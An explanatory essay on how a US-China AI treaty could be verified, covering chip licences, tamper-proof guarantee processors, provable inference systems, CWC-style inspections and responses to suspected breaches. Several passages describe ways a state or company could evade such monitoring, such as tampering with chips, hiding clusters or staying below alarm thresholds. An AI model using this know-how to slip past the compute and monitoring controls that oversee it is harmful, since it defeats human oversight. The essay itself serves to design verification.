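The chip needs no internet connection, because the owner can load the file by hand. Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. An H100 runs at roughly 1.7 billion cycles per second, so the licence would last just under a week. At 40 per cent utilisation, the chip would perform about 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP in that time. An owner would need more than 4,000 licences to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

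A regulator could therefore limit an owner's total compute, but not what the owner uses it for. A company with 10,000 chips serving customers would need 10,000 licences a week, and a week's licences would also be enough for two training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. Licensing works better for disabling stolen and smuggled chips, which would soon run out of licences, and for shutting down a site after other evidence reveals a violation.

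Existing chips could receive the mechanism through a firmware update if they reject firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed, prevent the owner from reinstalling an older version, and have some memory that an attacker can't easily change. Public documents suggest that the H100 meets all three conditions. Petrie estimated that a robust version would take about six months to develop and that, in the best case, manufacturers could deploy it within 12 months. A government would still have to make owners install it, for instance by requiring the update before they can buy more chips.

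The protected memory may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits. If 100 were free and each licence used one, weekly licences would exhaust them in about two years. Longer licences would use fewer bits, but the chip would keep running longer after the regulator decided to stop it. Owners might also stockpile licences, so Petrie suggests requiring an attestation that a chip has used its old licences before it gets more.

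The parties also have to decide who signs the licences. Anyone who steals a regulator's private key can issue licences, and anyone with the manufacturer's key can make altered firmware look genuine. Petrie proposes requiring several regulators' signatures on each licence, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group. With only two regulators, one American and one Chinese, requiring both signatures would let either government switch off the other's chips, while requiring only one would let each government approve whatever it wanted at home.

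### A secure processor beside the accelerator

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) would let a verifier check a more specific claim, such as "no run on these chips exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP". Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip, or a group of chips, in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor. This "guarantee processor" sits between the chip and the outside world and can read data and instructions going in either direction.

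To check a training run, each guarantee processor would record the work on its own chip and sign the record. The processors would exchange these records over encrypted connections and add up the operations. The verifier would receive a signed statement that the total was below the limit, without learning the exact total, the code or the data. The same system could support a statement about a whole set of chips over time, which a verifier needs to rule out a forbidden run on them.

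If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors erase the keys that sign these statements. The enclosure could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the chip permanently. The processor would need regular firmware updates, perhaps every three months, and would block the chip if the owner didn't install them.

The parties can use the processors only to report, or also to enforce rules. An enforcing version could halt a run at the limit or require approval from several states before a large one starts. A reporting version leaves governments to respond to violations, which may be enough if cheating isn't very attractive. In a simple model, Petrie and colleagues find that an agreement could hold under three conditions. Each side must expect at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe from uncoordinated development, detection must be fast enough to keep a cheater's chance of winning the race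 at or below 75 per cent, and winning must not be worth much more than 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement. These values are close to the break-even point, since cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, times as much as complying if catastrophe and defeat are both worth nothing. A government that valued victory more highly would have a reason to cheat.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers new hardware, retrofits, and changes to firmware or software alone. For existing servers, a custom network card could act as the guarantee processor for a whole server, with locks, seals and cameras in place of a purpose-built enclosure. The card could monitor data entering and leaving the server, but much less of what happens inside. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee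 (flexHEG) is feasible, but concede that early versions may have weaker security and support only simple rules, and that reaching a high standard could take several years.

They hoped that demand for protecting valuable models, together with a January 2025 American export rule requiring strong security at some foreign data centres, would bring in much of the money for development. The Trump administration withdrew that rule in May 2025. Companies still want to protect their models from theft, but that demand alone may not pay for the parts of the design that only a treaty needs, such as proof to a foreign government.

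Searching for software flaws involves the same computation whether the person intends to repair them or exploit them, so even a perfect guarantee processor could not distinguish the two. Compliance with a training cap doesn't depend on intent, so flexHEGs are better suited to a cap than to a rule about misuse.

### How long would a new feature take to spread?

Petrie cites an estimate that licensing hardware would take two to four years to appear in new chips. After that, coverage depends on how quickly new chips outnumber old ones:

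share covered = compute of chips with the feature ÷ compute of all chips still running

The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. IFP estimates American production in 2026 at 6.89 million B300s. If each B300 is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, that adds about 17 million H100-equivalents and brings the total to 37 million, an increase of roughly 85 per cent. This total doesn't include China's small output or subtract retired chips.

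The table starts when every new chip has the feature. One column assumes that the stock of chips keeps growing by 85 per cent a year, and the other assumes that annual sales stop growing. Both assume that no old chips are retired in the first four years.

| Years after the feature becomes standard | Stock grows by 85% a year | Sales stay constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 31% |
| 2 | 71% | 48% |
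| 3 | 84% | 58% |
| 4 | 91% | 65% |

Half of all compute would therefore have the feature one to two years after it became standard, or three to six years after development began. Large cloud companies usually write off servers over five or six years. If chips last six years, owners would retire the last ones without the feature eight to ten years after development began. They might keep these chips longer, especially if old chips were the only ones without controls.

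The percentage can make coverage look better than it is. In the faster case, 91 per cent of compute has the feature after four years, but all 37 million older H100-equivalents are still running. Less than 0.03 per cent of them could exceed a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP within days. A regime with a low cap therefore can't wait for new chips to replace the old ones, and would have to update or retrofit the old chips, monitor them from outside, or switch them off.

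### Whose chip is it?

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with American export limits on China. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors and publicly opposed adding remote off-switches, saying hackers could exploit them.

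The complaint was about export controls, but a treaty would raise the same concern in both countries. A chip that can send a signed report to an inspector might also send secrets to an intelligence agency, and one that stops working when its licence runs out might stop during a war. The United States would have equal reason to doubt a report from a Huawei chip.

Petrie and colleagues propose to publish the hardware designs and source code so that experts from each side can question every design decision. Engineers could start from open security designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. Inspectors would also oversee the factories that make the guarantee processors and enclosures. Updates would need signatures from several states so that no government could install a backdoor alone, but this requirement might delay urgent security repairs.

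A published design doesn't prove that the factory followed it, so inspectors would dismantle a random sample of chips. The sampling arithmetic is the same as for missing chips, but inspectors would also have to recognise a hidden change. Cankaya's doubts about mutually trusted electronics apply here too, because a guarantee processor that can be programmed for many rules is much more complex than a simple circuit.

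Physical tampering is a more immediate problem. Petrie argues that attacks on firmware licensing may need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. These obstacles would hinder smugglers more than a state, which can afford a laboratory and wouldn't need many chips to exceed a low cap. Surprise inspections would help, because the owner would have to hide the damage as well as defeat the mechanism.

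Relying on one vendor is also risky, because a flaw in its firmware or a stolen key could affect most of the monitored chips at once. Song notes that attestation tied to particular GPUs doesn't extend to Google's or Amazon's own processors. An agreement would need a common standard or a separate arrangement for each manufacturer.

Devices outside the chip avoid much of this dispute. Each government can supply its own network tap or card, inspect the other's, and replace a device without redesigning the accelerator. The devices can also work with chips from several makers. They collect less information than a guarantee processor would, but they are the more realistic choice for rival states in the next few years. On-chip reports could support them, but would be more useful between a national regulator and domestic companies that already trust the manufacturer than between rival states.

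### Proving which model gave a reply

With a cryptographic proof, it doesn't matter who made the chip that did the calculation, because the verifier can check the result on any ordinary computer. Anthropic released a research prototype called FlashProve on 2 November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* describes a test on Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, of which it uses about 17 billion for each token. The proof works in four broad steps:

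1. The provider publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the model's parameters without revealing them.
2. For a given request, the prover runs the model in whole-number arithmetic and keeps the intermediate results.
3. It encodes these results so that a false value changes much of the encoded data. A hash of that data then determines which positions the proof must reveal, so the prover can't choose convenient ones.
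4. The verifier checks these positions against the commitment, the prompt and the reply.

Random masking keeps the parameters secret. The commitment takes about 39 minutes to prepare and covers roughly 16 million requests. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) cites Anthropic as saying that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100.

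Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a rival system with different priorities:

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Main test model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| What a proof normally covers | One token of the reply | The whole reply, including random choices of words |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB | 111 to 500 MB |
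| Time to check | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 to 56 seconds on one processor core |
| Proving time compared with running the model | 70 to 95 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Keeps parameters secret | Yes | No |

The two ratios in the table aren't directly comparable because each system has its own baseline. FlashProve's baseline is the GPU time taken to process a prompt in vLLM, a widely used program for running models. Generating a reply usually takes more GPU time per token than processing a prompt, so the ratio would be lower if the baseline were the GPU time for a whole conversation. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that checking every token of a reply made no measurable difference to FlashProve's speed.

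FlashProve's main practical weakness is that companies don't normally serve the whole-number version of a model. Anthropic's researchers scored 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference, and none matched the whole-number model's first choice at every token. Solberg notes that even on plain text, the two versions preferred different next tokens at 7 to 9 per cent of positions. If mismatches were independent and occurred at 7 per cent of positions, a 100-token reply would match completely less than once in a thousand times. An honest company could therefore fail the strict check. A looser check accepts more replies but gives weaker evidence of how the model produced them.

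A company could serve the whole-number version instead. Solberg's software for this generates text at 79 per cent of the speed of an 8-bit floating-point version when handling 32 requests at once. The whole-number model's next token matched the original's at only 86 per cent of positions, though two newer models lost less than two percentage points on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics when converted to whole numbers.

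Song tries to avoid the problem by proving random pieces of the original floating-point calculation and allowing for rounding. By default, a reply can pass even if just under half of the computation is wrong. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation would take more than six times as many samples.

Regulators could use such proofs to check that a company serves only approved models, as Infobae mentions. They would need to get the model's fingerprint from someone other than the company. The proof also doesn't show that the model is safe. Outside evaluators could use the proofs to confirm that the model they tested is the one customers receive.

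None of this proves that no training took place. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s, serves customers on 1,000 of them and trains on the rest. It could supply a valid proof for every reply while the other 99,000 completed a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours. A proof covers a calculation, which the prover can repeat later on a different machine, so it doesn't show what any particular chip was doing at a given time.

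Combined with network taps, though, proofs could replace the sealed group of computers that reruns a sample of replies. The verifier would choose recorded replies at random, and the company would prove that the approved model produced them. Each proof takes a lot of computation, but this matters little for a sample, since one H100 could produce three hundred proofs of 1,024 tokens each in about 47 minutes. Proving every reply would take far more chips than serving the customers. The company would have to serve a version of the model that the proof system can reproduce, and the verifier would still need chip counts and power readings to look for work that never reached the taps.

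Proving a training run would take much more compute, because the proof has to cover every adjustment to the parameters. If the overhead were 70 times, as it is for FlashProve, proving a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twice the compute that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. A verifier could instead ask for proofs of a few randomly chosen parts of the run. These would support the developer's account of that run, but wouldn't show that the developer did no other training runs.

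## Inspecting sites, protecting secrets and judging a suspected breach

Inspectors may have to enter a data centre to look for training runs that a developer didn't declare. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as deployable today, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't monitor a site continuously. It also cites a four-level scale for AI audits. The top level combines short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception, and the researchers who devised the scale say that nobody can yet do an audit at that level.

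### An inspection from start to finish

No treaty sets out a procedure for AI data centres, but existing plans supply most of the parts. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes visits to check exported chips for the US Commerce Department, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules for visits to suspect sites. Suppose a data centre declares 10,000 H100s and says that they serve customers, but it draws more power than its logged work should need. An inspection might go like this:

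1. *Trigger.* The verifier asks for an explanation, and the answer doesn't account for the extra power.
2. *Notice.* The inspectorate tells the government which site it will visit and which rule is in question. The operator hands over its chip inventory, job logs and building plans.
3. *Entry.* The team confirms with its own equipment that it is at the right building, posts people at the exits and agrees on an inspection plan with its hosts.
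4. *Chip count.* Inspectors compare the serial numbers of randomly chosen chips with the registry, and look for machines that aren't on the list.
5. *Log check.* They choose hours at random and compare the job logs with the power and network records. They also have trusted computers rerun some of the jobs.
6. *Interviews.* They put the same questions to several employees separately and compare the answers.
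7. *Report.* They record the chips they checked, any discrepancies, the operator's explanations and what should happen next.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the interviews to an agreed list of questions so that employees don't reveal unrelated secrets. A large project has many people to interview. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to Gemini. Those numbers may fall as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

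Inspectors can wait days for access to a suspected site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, one state can demand a "challenge inspection" of another, which may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team enters the country. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, the accused government must start recording the vehicles that leave the site, and within 36 hours it must bring the team there. The two sides may then negotiate the site's boundary for up to another 72 hours, so the government can delay access until 108 hours after the team's arrival, or five days after the notice. The team has 84 hours for its work unless the government agrees to an extension.

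In those five days, 10,000 H100s could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run with two days to spare. Inspectors at the exits might catch someone removing 1,250 eight-chip servers, but a finished model fits on a portable disk, and the convention doesn't let them search departing staff or their private cars. An AI treaty would need stricter exit rules and much shorter deadlines. The convention already sets shorter deadlines for declared sites. The team must reach the perimeter within 24 hours, and for most of these sites, the opening briefing can delay it by no more than three hours.

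Scher and colleagues would avoid the delay at declared clusters by requiring continuous on-site verification. They compare this with American slaughterhouses, which cannot legally operate without government inspectors present. Sensitive sites could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreigners.

### Who decides that a visit takes place?

Inspectors make routine visits to declared sites, either on a schedule or at random. These visits don't imply an accusation, and they give inspectors a record of normal operation, but they won't uncover a cluster at an undeclared site. Inspectors can enter an undeclared building through a challenge inspection, but only if a state is willing to allege a breach.

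States are often unwilling to request a challenge inspection. In April 2018, a helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a residential building in Douma, Syria, killing about 43 people. The Chemical Weapons Convention had been in force for more than two decades, but Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, still described such a request as "uncharted territory". Syria also had Russia's protection. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a proposal published by Uppsala University in June 2026, that formal challenges tend to go unused when the violator has a great-power patron.

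They propose automatic triggers to avoid this problem. A monitoring network would collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud use, and an unusual reading would start an inspection without anyone having to make an accusation. States could still ask for visits, and the largest sites would get routine ones. The idea also seems useful for an agreement between the United States and China, where the suspect might be a great power. The United States might keep quiet about a suspicious Chinese site to protect a trade deal, and a smaller country might not dare to accuse either government.

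Automatic triggers will work only if false alarms are rare. If a network checked 1,000 sites every week and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of them, it would trigger 2,600 unnecessary inspections a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors civilian nuclear programmes, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the network would trigger about one unnecessary inspection a week, which a small inspectorate could handle. A violator who learned the trigger's threshold could still try to stay below it.

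The Uppsala researchers also looked at who carried out inspections under 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. States inspected each other 95 per cent of the time under two-party treaties, while multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors 47 per cent of the time. The researchers want a new international organisation because they are planning for a multilateral treaty. For a first agreement between only the United States and China, their figures suggest mutual inspection.

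Hiring could be difficult for either kind of inspectorate. Nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while the researchers estimate that senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. But most inspectors would count chips and compare records, which doesn't require a frontier researcher's skills. The inspectorate would need a smaller number of highly paid specialists to judge whether a log matches the work the chips did.

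### Lessons from nuclear inspections

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) distinguishes two systems of nuclear verification that proposals for AI often treat as one. IAEA safeguards check that material inside a country stays in civilian use. Arms control treaties let rival states check limits on each other's weapons.

The IAEA's main strength is cross-checking what a government reports against what its inspectors find and against outside information such as news reports and scientific papers (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). Facilities submit an itemised list of their nuclear material, and the agency calculates whether any is missing. A data centre could submit a similar list of its chips, servers, memory and networking equipment. Krawec rates the feasibility as low for now because no international body has the power to demand one.

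Accounting for every chip is weaker evidence of compliance than accounting for all uranium. Diverting nuclear material reduces a plant's stock, but a data centre can train a forbidden model without removing any chips. The IAEA also reaches its conclusions about each country roughly once a year, which would be far too slow for a training run that takes days.

New START, the American-Russian nuclear treaty, is a good example of how to count things without revealing too much about them. It allowed each side 18 inspections a year. At ten of these, inspectors could count the warheads on one missile, according to NTI's *New START Treaty*. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as each had its own cover. Every missile and bomber also carried a unique identifier, and Russia gave 48 hours' notice before certain new missiles left the factory, as Arms Control Association's *New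 START at a Glance* describes. Serial numbers and delivery notices for chips would work in much the same way.

New START could rely on few visits because they were thorough and the treaty's limits were simple. The earlier START I treaty had allowed 28 a year, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* points out that some of the newer inspections gathered information that had previously taken two. If a tenth of one side's missiles had carried extra warheads, ten random counts would have had about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of those missiles. Waiting a year for that result is tolerable because missiles take years to build. Counting warheads is also enough, because one above the limit is a violation even if nobody uses it, whereas a chip becomes part of a violation only when it runs a prohibited job.

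Inspectors sometimes had to identify a weapon as well as count it. Two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, had identical first stages, but the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by their neutron emissions. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) notes that no comparable signal shows how an AI model will behave. A verifier checking a compute cap has an easier task because it can at least measure chips and power use.

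How many inspections are enough is partly a political question. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to settle doubtful cases. Mark Daley, writing in War on the Rocks in August 2026, argues that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, rather than a technical calculation. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the treaty they signed that year didn't ban underground tests.

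Neither seven nor three inspections a year would be enough for AI training. If inspectors arrive on random days and can recognise a forbidden run only while it is under way, seven visits a year have about a 44 per cent chance of catching a 29-day run, and three visits have about a 22 per cent chance. For a three-day run, the chances fall to about 6 and 2 per cent. In 1963 inspectors could have used a seismic signal to work out where to look, and an explosion leaves traces in the rock, whereas an AI operator can delete a model and its logs.

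Panda concludes more broadly that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has. IPG-Journal's *Kein Wille, keine Kontrolle* makes the same argument about military AI. It adds that even New START, after decades of negotiation, opened only part of each arsenal to inspection, and that other nuclear powers allow no such inspections.

### What inspectors learn besides compliance

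Governments have a good reason to refuse inspections. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Daley summarises, argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one state can expose the other's weaknesses. An inspector who confirms that a base complies with a treaty may also learn how to attack it. The problem is worst when satellites can't verify compliance and inspectors have to enter buildings where permitted and forbidden work happen side by side.

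Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that some technologies are worse than others in this respect, depending on how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use and how deeply the technology is built into ordinary industry. A missile silo is easy to recognise and has no civilian purpose, but a fermenter might make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. The factory around the fermenter may also be full of unrelated trade secrets.

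The building that houses an AI cluster is easy to spot, but the same chips may serve customers, a research team and an intelligence agency. An inspector who asks how the chips are connected and how busy they are could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power and which sites support its armed forces.

Daley argues that better monitoring can make this conflict worse. Software that is better at spotting a forbidden run will also be better at extracting secrets from harmless records. The dates of compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory starts a new experiment, and a list of broken chips might reveal how reliable a country's hardware is. If the monitored government responds by sharing less, the verifier becomes less certain, and opponents of the treaty in its own country can use that uncertainty to demand more access. The verifier can also store the records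 and analyse them again years later with stronger AI.

This is a drawback, but states have accepted comparable ones. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, even though the lists could have helped an attacker. Whether a government accepts this drawback will depend on what it gets in return. Daley thinks a country that expects a permanent advantage from a small lead would have no reason to join, however well the inspectors kept its secrets.

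### Letting inspectors see less

Daley wants monitoring to be "filterable", meaning that the system separates the answer about compliance from everything else and the inspected side can check what the verifier collected and kept. He concedes that nobody knows whether AI monitoring can do this against a hostile state. There are three main ways to attempt it.

Managed access limits what inspectors see on site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or let inspectors choose only a certain number of buildings to enter. It may also restrict a chemical test to showing whether a banned substance is present. But it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing forbidden is hidden, for instance by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway.

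Random selection would also work well in a data centre, where inspectors could pick 20 racks out of several hundred. Covering the equipment and logging off the computers would not work well, because the inspectors are there to examine the computers. An AI treaty would have to protect the code and the model while leaving the serial numbers, cables and meters in view.

A neutral verification site, such as the jointly checked data centre in the Oxford report, moves the sensitive analysis to a place that both sides have secured. In Baker and colleagues' version, the verifier supplies and guards the computers, so it can trust their results. The prover controls the room around them, blocks radio signals, checks every outgoing message, supervises the operators and searches them as they leave. A bribed guard could defeat the arrangement, but companies already take that risk in their own buildings.

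The third way is to let the site release only a yes or a no. Baker and colleagues warn that even a few kilobytes could describe an algorithm, but a weekly yes or no about one cluster adds up to only 52 bits a year, about enough to spell a six-letter word.

Even an output this small doesn't solve Daley's problem with dates. If a company requested a verdict only when it finished a large run, its rival could count the runs. Issuing a verdict every week, whatever the chips had been doing, would hide the number of runs. A bare "no" is also hard to act on, because either a faulty machine or a secret training run would produce it. The parties need to agree in advance on when the verifier may ask for more detail.

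### How much is one positive result worth?

Suppose, for illustration, that investigators have a list of 1,000 buildings, and exactly one conceals a cluster. Their test flags 90 per cent of real clusters and 5 per cent of innocent buildings. It will probably flag the hidden site, but it will also flag about 50 of the other 999 buildings. A flagged building therefore has only about a 2 per cent chance of concealing the cluster.

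Each further test changes the odds by the same rule, provided that the tests are independent:

odds after a positive result = odds before × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

Here the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.05, or 18. The odds start at 1 to 999, and each positive result multiplies them by 18:

| Positive results | Innocent buildings with that many positives | Chance the hidden site has them all | Chance that a building with them is the hidden site |
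|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 90% | 2% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 81% | 24% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 73% | 85% |

Three positive results make a strong case, but they still leave about one chance in seven that the building is not a hidden site. Requiring all three would also miss a hidden site 27 per cent of the time, because it would test negative at least once. If a building had two positive results and then tested negative on the third, the probability that it is a hidden site would fall from 24 to about 3 per cent.

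Shortening the list of suspected buildings helps as much as improving the test. If sales records and an employee's tip narrowed the search to ten buildings, a single positive result would raise the probability to 67 per cent.

The 24 per cent figure assumes that the tests are independent. If the first test is a thermal image and the second is an electricity record, a cold-storage warehouse that draws steady power day and night might test positive on both. If half the innocent buildings that tested positive on the first test also did so on the second, two positives would mean a probability of about 3 per cent instead of 24. If all of them did, the second test would add nothing. Investigators should ask whether one innocent explanation could account for all their evidence. They should also check where each report came from, because a satellite analyst and a spy who both relied on the same informant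 have supplied only one piece of evidence.

### Can six layers fail together?

Baker and colleagues build their whole system around redundancy. They describe six layers of verification, which they call largely independent:

- security features built into AI chips
- network taps
- sensors that measure things like power use, combined with reruns of declared work
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
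- national intelligence

Each of the six layers, once fully developed, is supposed to be able to verify compliance by itself. If each had only a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation and they failed independently, all six would miss it about 1.6 per cent of the time.

However, the layers share some weaknesses. A small, loyal and closely watched team could defeat whistleblower programmes, interviews and informants at once. Taps and sensors may rely on the same trusted computers to analyse their data. If the three personnel layers always failed together, and the taps and sensors always failed together, the six layers would protect only as well as three independent ones. The chance of missing a violation would rise from 1.6 to 12.5 per cent.

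Some layers protect each other. A government that wanted to sabotage the security features in its chips would need engineers to find a flaw or alter a design, and any of those engineers might reveal the plan. But the technical layers aren't ready, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them for now. In an early phase, a verifier would therefore rely mostly on the layers that depend on people, which are the most likely to fail together.

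Extra layers are also wasted if they all cover the same part of the problem. Baker and colleagues point out that a prover who wants to cheat will choose the part where the verifier is weakest. If the verifier would catch 99 per cent of violations at declared sites but only 30 per cent of hidden clusters, the prover would build a hidden cluster and face a 30 per cent chance of being caught. Further spending should therefore go to the search for hidden clusters rather than to a better network tap.

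### Responding to a suspected breach

The evidence will often be ambiguous, so a verifier needs responses suited to a 2 per cent chance of a breach as well as an 85 per cent chance. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of steps, each more burdensome for the accused than the last.

The verifier starts by asking for clarification. Arms control treaties often set up a standing commission where experts from both sides can discuss an odd reading without making a public accusation. New START's commission was to meet at least twice a year, but an AI commission would have to answer within hours, at least for large clusters. In the example with 1,000 buildings, the verifier should respond to a single positive with a question, because about 50 innocent owners would test positive.

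If the answer doesn't help, the verifier can investigate the site more closely by checking more chips, rerunning more jobs or interviewing more people. Two positives would easily justify this. The next step is more intrusive access than the rules normally allow. The trusted computers might release more than a yes or a no, or selected people might read the declared code. The company's own employees could read it first, and foreign inspectors only if doubts remained.

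In extreme cases, the verifier could demand that some or all of the prover's declared clusters shut down during the investigation. Baker and colleagues treat this as an emergency measure because of the economic cost, but a short pause at one site may be cheaper than expected. If 100,000 H100s cost $3 billion and last five years, leaving them idle for 84 hours wastes about $6 million of their value, plus whatever the owner loses by turning customers away. Those chips could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in less than 84 hours, so pausing a large site with a low cap before investigating could make sense.

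Baker and colleagues suggest treating refusal of an inspection as a violation in itself and presuming that the government has something to hide, as in nuclear non-proliferation. They would also allow partial penalties for ambiguous cases. Otherwise a government could commit a series of small violations, each too uncertain to punish, that together amount to a large one.

The verifier also has to work out who is responsible. A company might have broken the rule without its government's knowledge, or a customer might have deceived a cloud provider. Baker and colleagues would require providers and governments to report violations that they could reasonably be expected to notice, so any that failed to report would share the blame.

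Penalties for a confirmed and serious breach could range from sanctions and export controls to cyberattacks and military strikes. The other side could also stop complying in response. Daley's model agreement has the parties decide beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be, so that they don't have to negotiate these terms during a crisis.

New START shows the risk of retaliating in kind. According to NTI, Russia halted inspections in August 2022, saying that American travel restrictions prevented its inspectors from working. In January 2023 the United States declared Russia noncompliant, and in February Russia suspended its participation but promised to keep to the limits on weapons. The United States responded by withholding its own data and notifications and suspending Russian inspections, which left each side knowing less about the other's weapons.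 If a similar dispute arose under an AI treaty, the injured party would do better to withhold something other than information, such as chip sales, and to keep its own sites open as long as the other side still sent inspectors.

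## Moving from one phase to the next as AI advances

An inspectorate can respond to an odd reading within hours, but starting a new phase takes much longer because governments have to negotiate it, engineers have to build the equipment, and technicians have to install it. A chip registry might take less than a year and monitoring equipment one to two years, while a new on-chip function might take three to six years to reach half of the world's compute. Nobody knows how long the negotiations would take. Eighteen months is a reasonable assumption for one phase, but an optimistic one if it has to include negotiations.

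### How quickly the frontier moves

OpenAI's GPT-4 was the most capable language model for about a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. No model since has led for nearly as long. Epoch AI researcher Jaeho Lee counted 17 changes in the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, as reported in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median model led for about seven weeks. At that pace, the lead would change about 11 times during one 18-month phase.

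The top-scoring model has changed at least once more since the count. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* puts GPT-6 Astra at the top in September, with a score of 166. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* shows that by mid-November Epoch AI was already testing GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2.

The score itself is a better guide for a verifier than the number of lead changes, which partly reflects how close the competitors are, since a model can take the lead by a fraction of a point. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length before answering. At the faster rate, the score rises 21 points in 18 months, about the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5. If negotiators had designed a phase around GPT-4o, GPT-5 would have been available by the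 time they finished installing it.

Other developers also catch up within a phase. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by more than 14. It also estimates that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have been about four months behind the frontier since January 2026. If the early phases don't limit training, an ability that one American company has at the start of an 18-month phase will probably be available in open-weight models before the phase ends, and a training cap in the next phase couldn't remove it from models already released.

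### How much less compute the same result needs

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less training compute each year. The effect compounds:

compute needed after *t* years = compute needed today ÷ (yearly improvement)*ᵗ*

For an 18-month phase, *t* is 1.5. The table shows three possible rates for a result that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today. The last column gives the size of the cluster that could produce that result in 30 days at 40 per cent utilisation. Today, that is about 9,600 H100s.

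| Yearly improvement | Compute needed after 18 months | H100s for a 30-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,900 |
| 6 times | 6.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 660 |
| 16 times | 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP | 150 |

The lowest rate has the most estimates behind it, but they don't all measure the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three of them. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold fall each year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold a year, but for the computation a finished model needs to solve a given problem. It uses the price of running open-weight models, because any company can offer them and competition should keep prices close to costs, and then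 divides out the falling price of hardware. Because this estimate is for inference, it can't confirm the two training figures, even though the numbers are close.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compares training compute with the length of task a model can complete, using models of different sizes from Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. It gives a figure of about 3.5 times a year.

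A sixfold fall each year in the training compute needed to reach a given capability is a middle value. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that almost all the evidence points to a severalfold fall each year, possibly tenfold or more. It also says that "algorithmic progress" is something of a misnomer, because part of the improvement comes from better data.

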